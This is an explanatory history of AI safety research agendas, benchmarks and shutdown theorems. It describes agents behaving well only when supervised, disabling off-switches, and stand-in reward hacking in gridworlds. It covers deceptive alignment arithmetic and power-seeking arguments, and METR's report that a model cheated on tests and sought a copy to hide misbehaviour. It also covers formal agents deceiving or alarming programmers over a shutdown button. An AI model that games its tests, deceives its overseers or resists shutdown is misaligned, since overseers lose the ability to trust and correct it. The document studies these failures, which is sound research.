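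The first proposed experiment used cartpole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent would receive rewards in a random 10 per cent of episodes, and researchers would check whether it learned nearly as fast as an agent that always received them. They could then try Atari games, where an agent would have to rely mostly on the score on the screen. A harder version would let the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, which would also test for reward hacking.

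In 2017 Amodei, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried something similar with human feedback. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the agent's reward. According to jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the system could request feedback only in the cases where it was most uncertain. Amodei and his colleagues later applied learning from human feedback to language models.

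All of this assumes that a person who spends enough time will judge correctly. The paper's ideal reward is how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours. That is a reasonable standard for cleaning an office, but overseers might not understand what Bostrom's superintelligent agent had done, however long they looked.

### Safe exploration

Anything that learns by trial and error has to try things whose results it doesn't know. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. In a common method of exploration, the agent occasionally chooses an action at random, without considering whether it is dangerous. In a video game the agent may only lose some points, but a robot helicopter that experiments with its propellers may destroy itself and learn nothing further.

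Safe exploration owed less than the other problems to the literature on existential risk. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called it arguably the most studied of the five, and much of the paper's section on it reviews existing work by engineers and machine learning researchers. Designers often program a fixed response to danger, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when they know everything that can go wrong, but nobody could list every way in which a program might damage a power grid.

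A more general method lets the agent explore freely only where it can recover from the worst possible mistake. A helicopter can try odd manoeuvres high above the ground, where a person or another program has time to rescue it. If the designers also have a trusted emergency program and a good model of flight, they can let the helicopter dive for as long as that program could still pull it out. Other researchers had proposed changing the objective so that the agent tries to improve its worst result instead of its average one.

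The agent could also ask a person before doing anything risky. It would then need to know which actions are risky, and to have something safe to do while it waits. A fast learner might ask more questions than people could answer, which brings back the problem of scalable supervision.

As an experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a collection of toy environments with different kinds of pitfall. The dangers would follow enough of a pattern for a careful agent to predict them, but vary too much for it to simply memorise them. The hope was that one design would eventually avoid catastrophes in all the environments. These catastrophes were things like crashed helicopters, but Bostrom shared the worry about mistakes that nobody gets a second chance to correct.

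### Distributional shift

Amodei had run into the last problem while working on speech recognition. He told Wiblin that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe Americans perfectly and then do terribly with a British or Indian accent. The paper's robot learns to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it encounters one.

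Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the distribution of the training data p₀ and the distribution in use p*. Its goal was a system that often performs well on p* and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can be more cautious or ask for help. Existing speech systems made more mistakes on noisy recordings and remained confident in their wrong answers.

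One existing method gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. It weights each example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where x is the input, such as a recording, and p*(x) and p₀(x) are its probabilities in the new data and the training data. Suppose 90 per cent of the training recordings are quiet and 10 per cent are noisy, and the system gets 6 per cent of words wrong in quiet recordings and 30 per cent wrong in noisy ones. Its average error on the training data is 8.4 per cent. If half the recordings in use are noisy, each noisy example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each quiet one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average error is then 18 per cent, which matches the system's error on the new mixture.

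If only one training recording in a thousand is noisy, each noisy example gets a weight of 500, and the estimate depends on a handful of recordings. If none is noisy, the method provides no information about noise. The method also assumes that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), which means that the same input calls for the same output in both settings. Without labelled data from the new setting, nobody can test that assumption, so the system may fail without warning. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered methods with weaker assumptions, some from econometrics, and training on many different distributions, but it did not claim a general solution.

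"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment to train a good speech system on a standard data set and make its confidence accurate on noisy and accented speech too. When the system reported 80 per cent confidence, for example, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time. It would not have to transcribe these recordings well, as long as its confidence was low when it was likely to be wrong, but it should not get worse at the original task.

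In interviews Amodei also used the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. He blamed both the classifier and the training photographs, most of which showed white people. He told Wiblin that the long-term version of the problem would be an artificial general intelligence that learned in a simulation and then accidentally broke things in the real world.

### Keeping a distance from superintelligence

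On its second page, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions Bostrom's superintelligent agents and sets them aside. It says that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. It cites two critics for this, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, who had both written responses to *Superintelligence*. It does not say that the scenarios are impossible or that Bostrom's reasoning is wrong.

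Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists other groups with related interests and puts Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". It acknowledges that MIRI has studied some of the same problems, including wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and describes its own work as the empirical study of practical problems in modern machine learning. A reader new to the subject could take this to mean that two groups had arrived at similar questions separately.

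"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took a good deal from the futurists. Besides Armstrong's post on reduced impact, it cited his work on making agents indifferent to certain outcomes, several papers on wireheading, and half a dozen papers from MIRI and its associates. It thanked Daniel Dewey, who had helped write the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. The institute had also given Christiano a grant. None of this was hidden, but most of it was in the references and acknowledgements, where only a curious reader would notice it.

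"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also changed how much space each part of the old argument received. The worry about omitted values became a full section with a formula and an experiment. The claim that people could not correct a far more capable agent, on which Bostrom's conclusion largely depended, appears mainly in a parenthesis about shutdown in the section on side effects. The paper calls shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right" and refers readers to other papers. It never mentions extinction. Its conclusion describes small accidents as a very concrete threat and says that the risk of larger ones is harder to gauge.

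### What the authors said they were doing

Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and said concerns about AI needed to be grounded in real machine learning research. He described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. In OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman mentioned that many researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. Both announcements presented the paper as an answer to vagueness, and neither mentioned Bostrom.

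Amodei was more forthcoming that August, in a conversation that Conn published for the Future of Life Institute. He told Baum that he had found scattered technical papers on particular failures and, separately, warnings from Bostrom and Yudkowsky about machines smarter than people, and that he wanted to work in the space between the two. He said that some of Bostrom's scenarios could come about through the five problems, if they occurred in a system more powerful than humans. He called his difference with the people who worried about those scenarios "more tactical". He thought researchers should study failures they could test now, so they could find out when they were wrong.

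In July 2017 he told Wiblin that this presentation was a choice. He said many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, and even those who knew better were afraid of encouraging that idea. He responded by doing research that pointed towards artificial general intelligence without mentioning it in every other sentence. His "explicit strategy" was to find problems with both short-term and long-term versions, work on the short-term ones, and update the methods as systems improved. He compared this to reinforcement learning, which researchers use for problems ranging from crossing a grid to playing Go.

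He did not claim that the list was complete. He thought powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, but he was less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. Unlike some people at MIRI, he did not think disaster was likely. He guessed there might be a better than even chance that safety would prove manageable. But he saw no reason in principle why a badly handled system could not destroy humanity, a view the paper does not state so directly.

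Earlier that month, Amodei had told the blogger jefftk that safety projects should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning research, even for someone who did not care about the long term. Jefftk asked why industry wouldn't then do the work anyway. Amodei replied that companies would do too little of it because it was difficult and its benefits came more in the long run than in the short run. He had already noticed a drawback of this standard at OpenAI, where some colleagues saw his projects as just machine learning, with no obvious connection to artificial general intelligence, and he had to explain the connection.

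Several of the people involved later founded the AI company Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among its co-founders, Amodei joked that he had started the paper to put off another project. He said he and Olah had wanted to connect an abstract subject to the machine learning of the time. Another speaker, almost certainly Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He recalled that they had set out to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at different institutions. He said he had talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

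This gives another reason for the choice of problems, one compatible with what the authors said in 2016. They could want both better experiments and more allies, and a list of problems that respectable researchers already accepted would help with both. Safe exploration, for example, had a large literature and few opponents, so it suited a paper meant to build agreement whether or not it was among the most important risks from advanced AI. The speaker thought the paper was important as a "consensus-building exercise" but had not held up so well as a list of problems. He said they were "not really the right problems", but did not say what the right ones would have been.

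## Later restatements and the tests that made the problems measurable

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments but did not run them. Researchers who wanted to study side effects still had to build their own test environments and decide what counted as success, so their results would have been hard to compare. In 2017 eight researchers at DeepMind built a shared set of tests.

### A reward and a hidden score

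In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues pointed out that shared data sets such as ImageNet had often sped up machine learning research, and that safety research had nothing comparable. Their tests take place on boards of at most ten squares by ten, where an agent moves up, down, left or right one square at a time. The agent loses 1 point with each step, and on several boards it gains 50 for reaching a goal square.

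Each board has two scoring rules. The reward function, R, sets the points the agent receives as it learns. The performance function, R*, scores the same behaviour by what the designers wanted, and the agent never receives this score. The two rules differ on half of the boards and are identical on the rest, where the agent only has to earn its reward under awkward conditions. Researchers train the agent on R, then calculate both totals. If the agent scores well on R and badly on R*, the gap measures the failure. Russell's factory controller had needed a second measure of this kind because it was a success by its own objective.

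On one board, the short route to the goal (say, 4 steps) crosses a yellow square, and a longer route (say, 8 steps) avoids it. Each episode has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the agent can see from the start whether one is present. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the yellow square only if the supervisor is present, but R* subtracts the 30 points either way.

1. With the supervisor present, the short route earns 50 − 4 − 30, or 16 points, and the long route earns 42. The agent learns to take the long route.
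2. With the supervisor absent, the short route earns 46 and the long route still earns 42. The agent learns to take the short route.
3. R* gives the unsupervised short route only 16 points, because it always counts the penalty.

Over many episodes this agent averages 44 points on the reward R and 29 on the performance measure R*. An agent that always took the long route would average 42 on both. Training therefore favours a strategy that earns 2 more points of reward but performs 13 points worse.

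Leike and colleagues compared this to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. They also cited Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a superintelligent machine behaves well until it can safely stop doing so. Anyone could now use the board, which they had designed with Max Harms and others at MIRI, to test for a very simple version of the treacherous turn.

The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each board. They repeated this 20 times with different random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to take the short route when the supervisor was away. On a board where the agent earned points for tomatoes that looked watered, both learned to stand in a bucket that made every tomato look watered. On a small version of the boat race that Amodei had described, both moved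 back and forth over one square instead of going round the track. Both also ignored whether they could move a box back after pushing it.

Leike and colleagues expected these failures, because neither algorithm had any way to discover R*. They admitted that the tests could seem unfair, since an agent has no obvious way to tell that the bucket is a trick and not, say, a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. They replied that designers often get rewards wrong in practice, and said they wanted agents to follow the spirit of an objective, which an agent might do by preferring actions it can reverse or by asking people for feedback. A reader could have worked out most of the first results for A2C and Rainbow from the rules, but those results gave later researchers a baseline for testing such remedies.

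A2C and Rainbow did differ on a board with an off-switch. The agent has to pass through a square that stops it half the time, but it can first take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. Earlier theory had predicted this, because Rainbow's method of learning does not depend on who chose the actions it learns from. Even so, the researchers had to change Rainbow's code slightly so that it learned from the action the interruption had forced on it rather than the one it had tried to take.

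The agents also had trouble on the boards where R and R* were the same. On one board, the researchers trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. Rainbow then averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. On an island board, both algorithms learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning, even though the agent could see how far away the water was.

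Leike and colleagues still thought that wrong rewards deserved more attention than these failures. An agent that falls into lava loses reward and so has a reason to become more robust, but an agent with a faulty reward function has no reason to correct the fault. This argument is quite close to Bostrom's, and they said openly that they had chosen the problems with very powerful agents in mind.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" also acknowledged the limits of its tests. Each performance function R* worked for only one board, and a researcher who looked at it could easily write an agent that passed without solving anything more general. The paper left out scalable supervision because it was hard to represent on a grid. It also warned that such tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that a system has none.

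### MIRI tries machine learning

MIRI had also been trying to reach machine learning researchers. In May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems", MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would spend most of the next year or more on a new agenda about machine learning. Until then it had mostly studied idealised reasoners. Jessica Taylor, who worked on the new agenda, presented it that year at an effective altruism conference. According to MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), her premise was that future general AI systems might plausibly have a lot in common with existing systems.

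MIRI's agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), lists eight research problems. Several overlap with the five in "Concrete Problems", and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) includes a chart that matches them up. For example, "impact measures" is MIRI's name for avoiding side effects. MIRI said that its older research started with the problems people understood least, while "Concrete Problems" started with those that were easiest to connect to existing work. The new agenda was somewhere in between.

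Taylor and colleagues added the condition that solutions should still work on much more capable systems, so they rejected any fix that depended on the system not discovering some fact or strategy. A hard-to-fool camera might keep an office robot honest for years, but it would not meet this condition.

The condition is easiest to see in mild optimization, their name for the problem of building a system that does a job well without doing everything possible to improve its score. Bostrom had suggested an agent that stops at "good enough", though he acknowledged that it could still choose an extreme plan. If its job is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible. That plan easily passes the test, so the agent may carry it out.

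Taylor's alternative was a "quantilizer", which ranks a collection of plans by their chance of success and picks one at random from the top 1 per cent. This makes any given plan at most 100 times more likely to be chosen than if the agent picked at random from the whole collection. If one plan in a million is disastrous, the risk of disaster is therefore at most one in 10,000. An agent that always chose the top-ranked plan would cause a disaster if that plan was the disastrous one. But nobody knew how to find a collection of plans for a complicated task in which the best plans were good enough and the ordinary ones were safe.

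Taylor and colleagues also proposed a test for mild optimization. Researchers would build Atari-style games with bugs that a player could exploit only through a very clever sequence of moves, then look for methods that scored well without using the bugs.

The agenda was much more open about its origins than "Concrete Problems". It refers to the dangers in *Superintelligence* early in its introduction, and one of its eight problems is how to remove an agent's incentives to deceive its operators and compete for resources. It also warns that an agent with a reason to resist correction has a reason to hide faults in its objective from its programmers. At the same time, MIRI replaced "superintelligence" with "machine intelligence" in the title of its 2014 agenda. It said the new title, which begins "Agent foundations", would make the difference between the two agendas clearer.

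### Interesting problems and prestige

By 2021 machine learning had changed enough for another list of problems. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, could do many tasks they had not been specifically trained for. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided safety research into four problems. Two of its four authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also worked on "Concrete Problems".

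- **Robustness** means building models that keep working during rare events and deliberate attacks.
- **Monitoring** means detecting misuse, knowing when to trust a model's output, and finding abilities or faults that its makers did not know about.
- **Alignment** means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, even when those values are hard to specify.
- **External safety** means using machine learning to reduce dangers in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks.

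Hendrycks and colleagues listed alignment as one of four problems, although on the Alignment Forum it was already the name of a whole field. Their paper also gave organisations more attention than the earlier lists had. They argued that competition could push companies to neglect safety, and gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

Many of the problems already had a natural way to measure performance. A researcher can check a model's confidence, as "Concrete Problems" had proposed for speech systems, by counting how often the model is right. A "backdoor" is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an attacker supplies the right trigger. For example, a face recognition system might work normally but open the door for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Researchers can plant a backdoor themselves, so they know the right answer when they test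 a method for finding one.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly wrote about stop signs, financial crashes and computer security, but said little about human extinction. Hendrycks explained why in the Alignment Newsletter, most of whose readers already knew why AI might be dangerous. He thought the problems needed thousands of researchers, and wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on safety. He argued that research only about AGI would never attract that many people, and that researchers would be more likely to prepare for unfamiliar risks if they were first persuaded to deal with existing ones.

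He therefore gave up on what he called "alignment philosophy arguments" and decided to try to win researchers over with interesting problems and to make safety work prestigious. The paper avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate them. To avoid "needless dismissiveness", it left existential risks implicit, only hinted at them, or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He also told the newsletter's readers to stop sneering at people whose research was useful in both the short and the long term, and to welcome very able researchers who did not post on internet forums. He was less keen on small simulated worlds than the DeepMind group had been, because most machine learning researchers worked on text and images and he thought they could study many of the relevant problems there.

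He then gave the newsletter's readers the connections that the paper had left out or only hinted at.

| Problem in the paper | What a researcher would work on | Hendrycks's reason for connecting it to existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks | Models that people cannot easily trick | A model that stands in for human values must withstand a system that tries to exploit its errors |
| Detecting anomalies | Warnings about unusual inputs or uses | It could reveal engineered diseases, deceptive systems and systems out of control |
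| Honest outputs | Models that state only what they believe | It would prevent many treacherous turns |
| Hidden functions | Methods for finding backdoors | A backdoor is a sudden change in behaviour, as a treacherous turn would be |
| Computer security | Using machine learning to defend software | Thieves could spread powerful models, which might be worse than spreading nuclear weapons |

Some of these connections are closer than others. A tool that detects planted backdoors is detecting something very much like a treacherous turn, although nobody would have planted the turn. The argument for computer security research is less direct because it depends on further beliefs about what powerful models could do and who would steal them. Hendrycks also found that some well-informed readers of his drafts thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same problems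 were the most critical. The authors responded by including most of the research directions.

### Deception and power-seeking return

Steinhardt had helped write both lists, which mostly avoided thought experiments. In January 2022 he defended their use in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts that he also published on LessWrong. He contrasted an "Engineering" approach to the risks, which most machine learning researchers preferred, with a "Philosophy" approach, whose followers were willing to reason about future systems without knowing many details. He guessed that the median researcher had about 0 per cent sympathy for Philosophy. He had started out mostly on the Engineering side.

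He changed his mind partly because machine learning systems sometimes acquire new abilities abruptly as they grow. He and two colleagues had found that reward hacking could also appear abruptly. A researcher who studies only today's systems has no evidence about when a problem absent from them will begin. In a reply to a reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he said that the field usually mixed 95 per cent empiricism with 5 per cent philosophy. He recommended something closer to an even split, though he favoured 70 per cent empiricism in his own work because he loved data.

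His main example, in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, was deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that training will not change its goals. He asked readers to assume that a model already has a reward function different from its designers' and plans perfectly to maximise it.

Suppose such a model earns 1 point per step for doing what it prefers and nothing for doing what its designers want. Training lasts 100 steps, after which people use the model indefinitely without changing it. If it does what it prefers from the start, training will remove that behaviour after 10 steps. If it waits until training ends, it can do what it prefers for as long as people use it. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting immediately is worth about 6.5 points and waiting is worth less than a thousandth of a point, so the model reveals its goal and training corrects it.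 With a discount factor of 0.999, starting immediately is worth about 10 points and waiting is worth about 905, so the model does what its designers want until training ends.

Steinhardt did not think this was likely to happen exactly as written. He saw no clear reason why a model would come to maximise a reward function of its own, when one that pursued its designers' goals would do equally well in training. He also thought a model would probably learn what its designers rewarded before it learned to make long-term plans. But he thought something similar could still happen, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which was built from layers of uranium. The reactor would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 and nobody in control it would kill everyone nearby within two hours. Enrico Fermi knew in advance where that threshold was, and Steinhardt thought nobody had comparable knowledge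 about AI.

He wanted experiments to supply some of this knowledge. In one, researchers would measure how often neural networks fooled people who had 5 seconds, 2 minutes or half an hour to judge an answer. More generally, he wanted to know how reward hacking depended on the quality of supervision and the ability of the model. He expected better supervision to reduce it and greater ability to increase it, but nobody knew by how much.

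Later that year Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, covered much more of the original argument. They wrote for machine learning researchers, and complained that most earlier warnings had relied on abstract ideas from classical AI, while the few about modern methods had been very informal. They assumed developers would build AGI much like the language models of the time, by first training a large network to predict data such as text and then rewarding it for answers that people liked. The argument has three steps.

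1. **The model learns to please its judges.** People reward what looks good to them. In an earlier experiment by Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. It learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grab it. A model that knows how people check its work could save its tricks for the occasions when nobody will notice.
2. **It acquires goals that go beyond its training.** In a simple game, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them always helped. When researchers made keys plentiful, the agent competently went on collecting more keys than it could use.
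3. **It seeks power.** Instrumental convergence gives a model with large goals a reason to do so. If the model understands its training, it also has a reason to behave well until the training is over, as in Steinhardt's example.

This restored Bostrom's argument, including his fear that people could not correct a more capable agent, in a form that machine learning researchers could at least inspect. Ngo and colleagues went further than "Concrete Problems" had. They wrote that such systems could irreversibly undermine human control of the world, and they called releasing power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk, even if nobody could say exactly how the systems would gain power.

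The evidence is strongest for the first step. Researchers had repeatedly observed reward hacking, even in simple environments. The second step rests mostly on small experiments like the one with the keys, and Ngo and colleagues said it was an open question to what extent existing networks planned towards goals. For the third, they relied partly on theorems and partly on arguments about systems that did not yet exist. In later revisions they added tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. It correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. It could also tell whether news articles might have been part of its training data. A deceptive model would need these abilities, but an honest model could have them too.

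Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) had reworded the abstract by the time the paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In the earlier version, they opened their argument by saying that AGIs could learn to pursue goals in conflict with human interests unless people made a substantial effort to prevent it. In the conference version, they first say that they examine "the technical difficulty of fine-tuning hypothetical AGI systems", and only then warn that such systems could learn to deceive.

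### Problems for other disciplines

Restating the problems for machine learning researchers still left out most mathematicians, economists and theoretical computer scientists. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with about £15 million. Its research agenda describes alignment problems separately for several established disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cryptography. The institute said openly that it was concerned people could lose control of very capable systems, but a complexity theorist could work on one of its questions without having an opinion about that risk.

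Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have long asked how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. Supervising a superhuman machine poses the same problem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, proposed with Christiano and Amodei that two AI systems debate each other before a human judge. They showed that, in an idealised model, a debate between perfect players would let the judge settle questions far too hard for the judge to work out alone.

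Real debaters are not perfect. A dishonest one might present an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Complexity theorists can look for rules that defeat this tactic, and game theorists can ask whether honesty is then the best strategy for both players. Such work revisits the weak point in the 2016 treatment of scalable supervision, the assumption that a person who spent enough time would judge correctly. A proof about ideal debaters would still not show that training produces anything like them.

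### Measuring reward hacking in language models

Language models now write a great deal of software, so researchers can look for reward hacking in a more realistic setting than the tomato-watering gridworld. Programmers usually check code by running tests on it. The tests act as the reward, and the instructions describe what the programmer wants. A model can pass the tests by writing good code, but it may also be able to edit them, or write a program that recognises them and returns the expected answers.

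In 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, who also co-wrote "Unsolved Problems", published ImpossibleBench, which makes these tricks easy to count. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that returns 4, a test might require 5. An honest model should fail or report the conflict. A model can pass only by putting the tests ahead of the instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. This method measures cheating without any guesswork about what a model intended, but only on tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

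On ordinary tasks, somebody has to decide what counts as cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. This differs from how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

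METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to get a better score. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

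| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. Counting cheating as success is like scoring an agent on R, and counting it as failure is closer to scoring it on R*. But a model that cheated might have been able to finish the task honestly, so the 11.3 hours estimated by counting cheating as failure could understate its ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol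 cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result. The cheating rate is also uncertain, because it covers only the cheating METR detected, and METR thought the wording of the prompts and instructions could affect it.

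METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so obvious, because if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Ngo and colleagues had made the same point about punishing models for the tricks that people notice. The incidents OpenAI reported already gave some reason to take this concern seriously, since they included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

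## Theorems on whether an agent lets itself be switched off

Operators can turn off a misbehaving AI system unless it has found a way to stop them. Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that almost any goal would give a system a reason to look for a way. A few researchers set out to define the agent and the off-switch precisely, so that they could prove when the agent would resist.

### A button and a utility function

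MIRI announced the first of these papers, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), in October 2014. The paper uses "corrigibility" to mean an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers. It also requires that such an agent not deceive its programmers and that, if its shutdown button breaks, it repair the button or at least tell them.

"Corrigibility" studies a shutdown button in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function S that rewards shutting down. They must combine N and S into one function that meets five requirements.

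1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get them to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it maximises N.

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers are 50 per cent likely to press the button. By giving up 1 point of normal work, the agent can either deceive them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Its expected score depends on how many points it gets for shutting down.

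| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Deceive them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets 0 points for shutting down, it deceives the programmers so that they leave it running. If it gets 20, it alarms them into shutting it down, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. It leaves them alone when shutting down is worth the same as carrying on, but the value of carrying on changes all the time. For example, it rises suddenly if the agent wins the lottery.

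Armstrong had already suggested a way to keep the two values equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its first action and

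f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

E is the expected value, and the bar means "given that". The extra term f(a) makes up any difference between the two cases, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because f(a) does not depend on its second action.

But the agent now chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and it can save a minute by leaving out the code that makes the machines stop on command. If somebody presses the button, the machines will keep going, which has very low utility under S. The term f(a) fully offsets that loss, so the agent leaves the code out. It would do so however small the saving and however bad the result, which violates the fourth requirement.

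The formula also rewards the agent for getting the button pressed after bad news. Suppose N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10, and f(a) raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that the programmers would press it.

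Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem seemed harder to them because the last two requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly as N recommends until somebody presses the button will make no effort to keep the button working. They also doubted that shutting down would be easy to define. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

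Soares and colleagues had shown that particular formulas fail, but did not claim that every formula must. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) later proposed dropping the third requirement and giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control and could reach its own button, it would press it and do nothing worse. They argued that the danger of the AI manipulating people into pressing the button was less serious than Soares and colleagues had thought.

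"Corrigibility" appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics, held alongside AAAI's January 2015 conference in Austin. Soares and colleagues wrote that failing to produce corrigible agents seemed reason enough to abandon a project. They cited Bostrom's treacherous turn in a footnote but did not mention extinction. They stressed that the shutdown button was a toy model and that they did not expect to install one. Their results apply to an agent that perfectly maximises a function its programmers wrote down. Nobody writes such a function for a language model, so the failures and the proposed solution do not carry over directly.

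### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

An agent that learns by trial and error could come to avoid being switched off without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth about 0.5 points on average, less than sorting earns, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers would rather have the other boxes brought in. Another robot might learn to disable the switch.

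Orseau, who worked at DeepMind, and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. When somebody presses the button, a fixed set of instructions takes over the agent's actions, for example to move it away from a cliff. They called an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still eventually learns to act as if there would never be another.

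Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, each keep a table of values Q(s, a). Each value is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry towards a target.

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest value of any action in the next state).
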